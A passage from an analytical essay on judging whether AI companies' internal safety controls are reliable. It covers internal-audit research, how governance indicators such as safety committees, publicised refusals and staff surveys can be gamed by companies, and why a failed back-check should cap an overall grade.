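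Ege's study also does not prove that competent auditors prevent misconduct, because honest companies may hire better auditors. After misconduct came to light, companies hired more experienced and more highly certified internal auditors than similar companies did, which suggests that boards believe competence helps. But when Ege tried two factors that might change audit quality without otherwise affecting misconduct, neither gave usable support for the main result.

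A later study, *Internal Audit Quality and Financial Reporting Quality* (Abbott, Daugherty and colleagues, 2016), used a better measure of independence. It found that internal audit improved companies' accounts only when it was both competent and independent. The data came from 189 heads of internal audit at large American companies. In an earlier survey cited in the paper, 96% of such heads said they reported to the audit committee, so instead of reporting lines the study measured the committee's influence over internal audit compared with management's. It measured competence by the average hourly cost of the department's resources, a crude proxy.

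Ege tested for the same kind of joint effect and didn't find it, but the studies used different outcomes and, probably more importantly, different measures of independence. In Britain, Ismael and Kamel found that competence did more than independence to reduce the flattering of reported earnings.

The case for needing both is partly just arithmetic. A danger reaches the board only if the team finds it and then reports it:

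P(board learns of a danger) = P(team finds it) × P(team reports it, given that it found it).

The share of dangers that a team reports to the board is the share it finds multiplied by the share of those it reports. A skilled but timid team that finds 90% and reports 20% of those tells the board about 18% of all dangers, as does a brave but weak team that finds 20% and reports 90% of those. A team that finds 60% and reports 60% of those tells the board about 36%. If testers find only 10% of the dangers in a new model, the board can't learn of more than 10% from them, even if they are perfectly independent.

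AI testing has no established professional certificate that could measure competence. The share of planted faults a team finds is a more direct measure anyway.

### What happens once indicators earn a reward

An indicator that predicts well can stop doing so once companies try to score highly on it. Suppose half of all companies have reliable controls, and 80% of the reliable companies and 20% of the others have a safety committee with a veto. A company with such a committee then has an 80% chance of being reliable. Now suppose governments buy AI only from companies with such a committee. Soon 95% of reliable companies and 90% of unreliable ones have one, at least on paper. The chance that a company with a committee is reliable falls to 0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.90), or 51%, barely above the 50% chance for any company.

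Leadership can easily create a committee without power by appointing friendly members, sending them papers the night before a meeting, or settling the difficult questions elsewhere. The charter may still include a veto that the committee never uses.

Counting refusals can make a company look more cautious than it is. The company might submit a model that it never intended to sell, let the safety team reject it, and publish the decision as proof of its caution. It could also abandon a weak product for commercial reasons and say it did so for safety.

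A manager can coach a staff survey without anyone lying, just by mentioning a week beforehand that a large customer will see the results. Answers about how comfortable people feel are especially easy to influence. Answers to factual questions, such as how many planned tests the team dropped before the last launch, are harder to coach because an assessor can compare them with the test plan.

Stelling and colleagues recognise that public ratings may encourage companies to make strong promises mainly for the sake of their reputation. Legal penalties could make such promises more expensive. They note that California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a company's own framework, although it is unclear what counts as a violation. Anthropic took in about $1 million in revenue every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026. Penalties for broken promises also give companies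 a reason to promise less or to make vaguer promises.

An indicator is trustworthy when it harms an unreliable company more than a reliable one. Random back-checks do this because both companies pay for the testing, but the unreliable one also has its bad verdicts exposed. Shelving a profitable model is expensive, but both companies lose the same revenue, and a rich company may be willing to pay once for a good reputation.

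| Easy to fake | Harder to fake |
|---|---|
| A safety committee with a veto in its charter | Minutes, open to an outside assessor, of launches that the committee changed or stopped |
| A publicised refusal | A refusal of a model whose revenue forecast the company gave to an outsider before testing |
| A survey that finds staff comfortable | Factual questions that an outside organisation puts to current and former staff |
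| A review by a chosen partner | Cases drawn at random, by a reviewer who can publish the result without permission |
| A promise of computing power for safety tests | Logs of the computing power the team actually used |

Companies can still game the harder versions of these measures, for example by holding the real discussion before the minuted meeting or giving the outsider a misleading forecast. But this takes more people and planning, and it leaves documents that could later embarrass them.

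### Combining a good score on paper with a failed back-check

Averaging indicators, the usual way to combine them, can hide a very low score. Suppose a company scores 90 for its reporting lines, 85 for its whistleblower policy, 80 for its staff survey and 10 for its back-check. The average is 66, which looks respectable even though the back-check score means that the safety team's assessments are mostly wrong.

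Averaging the success rates of a company's controls is inappropriate because the controls often work as a chain. The tests must find the danger, the team must report it, leadership must act on the report, and the safeguard must hold. If each step works 90% of the time when the earlier ones have worked, the chain works 0.9⁴ of the time, or 66%. If testing finds only 20% of dangers while the other steps stay at 90%, the four rates average about 73%, but the chain works only 15% of the time. Adding a second control that doesn't depend on the first would improve the result, but a better policy document would not.

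Nobody knows these probabilities for a real AI company, so multiplying them would give false precision. A simpler rule is to report three results separately (the written protections, the record of past verdicts and the back-check) and cap the overall grade at the back-check's grade.

That rule gives the back-check a lot of influence, so a single unlucky sample shouldn't decide the outcome. If a team misses 4 of 10 planted faults, its true miss rate could be anywhere from about 12% to 74%. The assessor should decide in advance what counts as a failure, and draw more cases if the result is borderline. A large gap in favour of release should also count for more than scattered errors of the same size.

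Companies also often adopt written protections together. A company that hires a consultant to improve its governance may acquire a committee, a risk officer and a whistleblower policy in the same month. Suppose each of four such indicators is 1.5 times as common among reliable companies as among unreliable ones. If the indicators were independent, finding all four would raise the odds that a company is reliable from even to about 5 to 1. If they all came from the same project, the odds would be closer to 1.5 to 1.

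If the company also fails a back-check, and that result is ten times as common at unreliable companies, the odds that its controls are unreliable become about 2 to 1 in the first case and almost 7 to 1 in the second. So even an assessor who generously counts every written protection separately should conclude that the controls are probably unreliable.

Written protections are more useful when a company passes its back-check, because the assessor can then use them to judge how long the team's current accuracy will last. If two teams are equally accurate today but only one has a protected budget and a head whom the chief executive can't dismiss, that team's accuracy is more likely to survive a change of leadership.

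If a company refuses a back-check, the assessor should record the result as unknown and withhold any grade that depends on it. If the assessor averaged the company's other scores instead, a company that expects to fail would do better by refusing.
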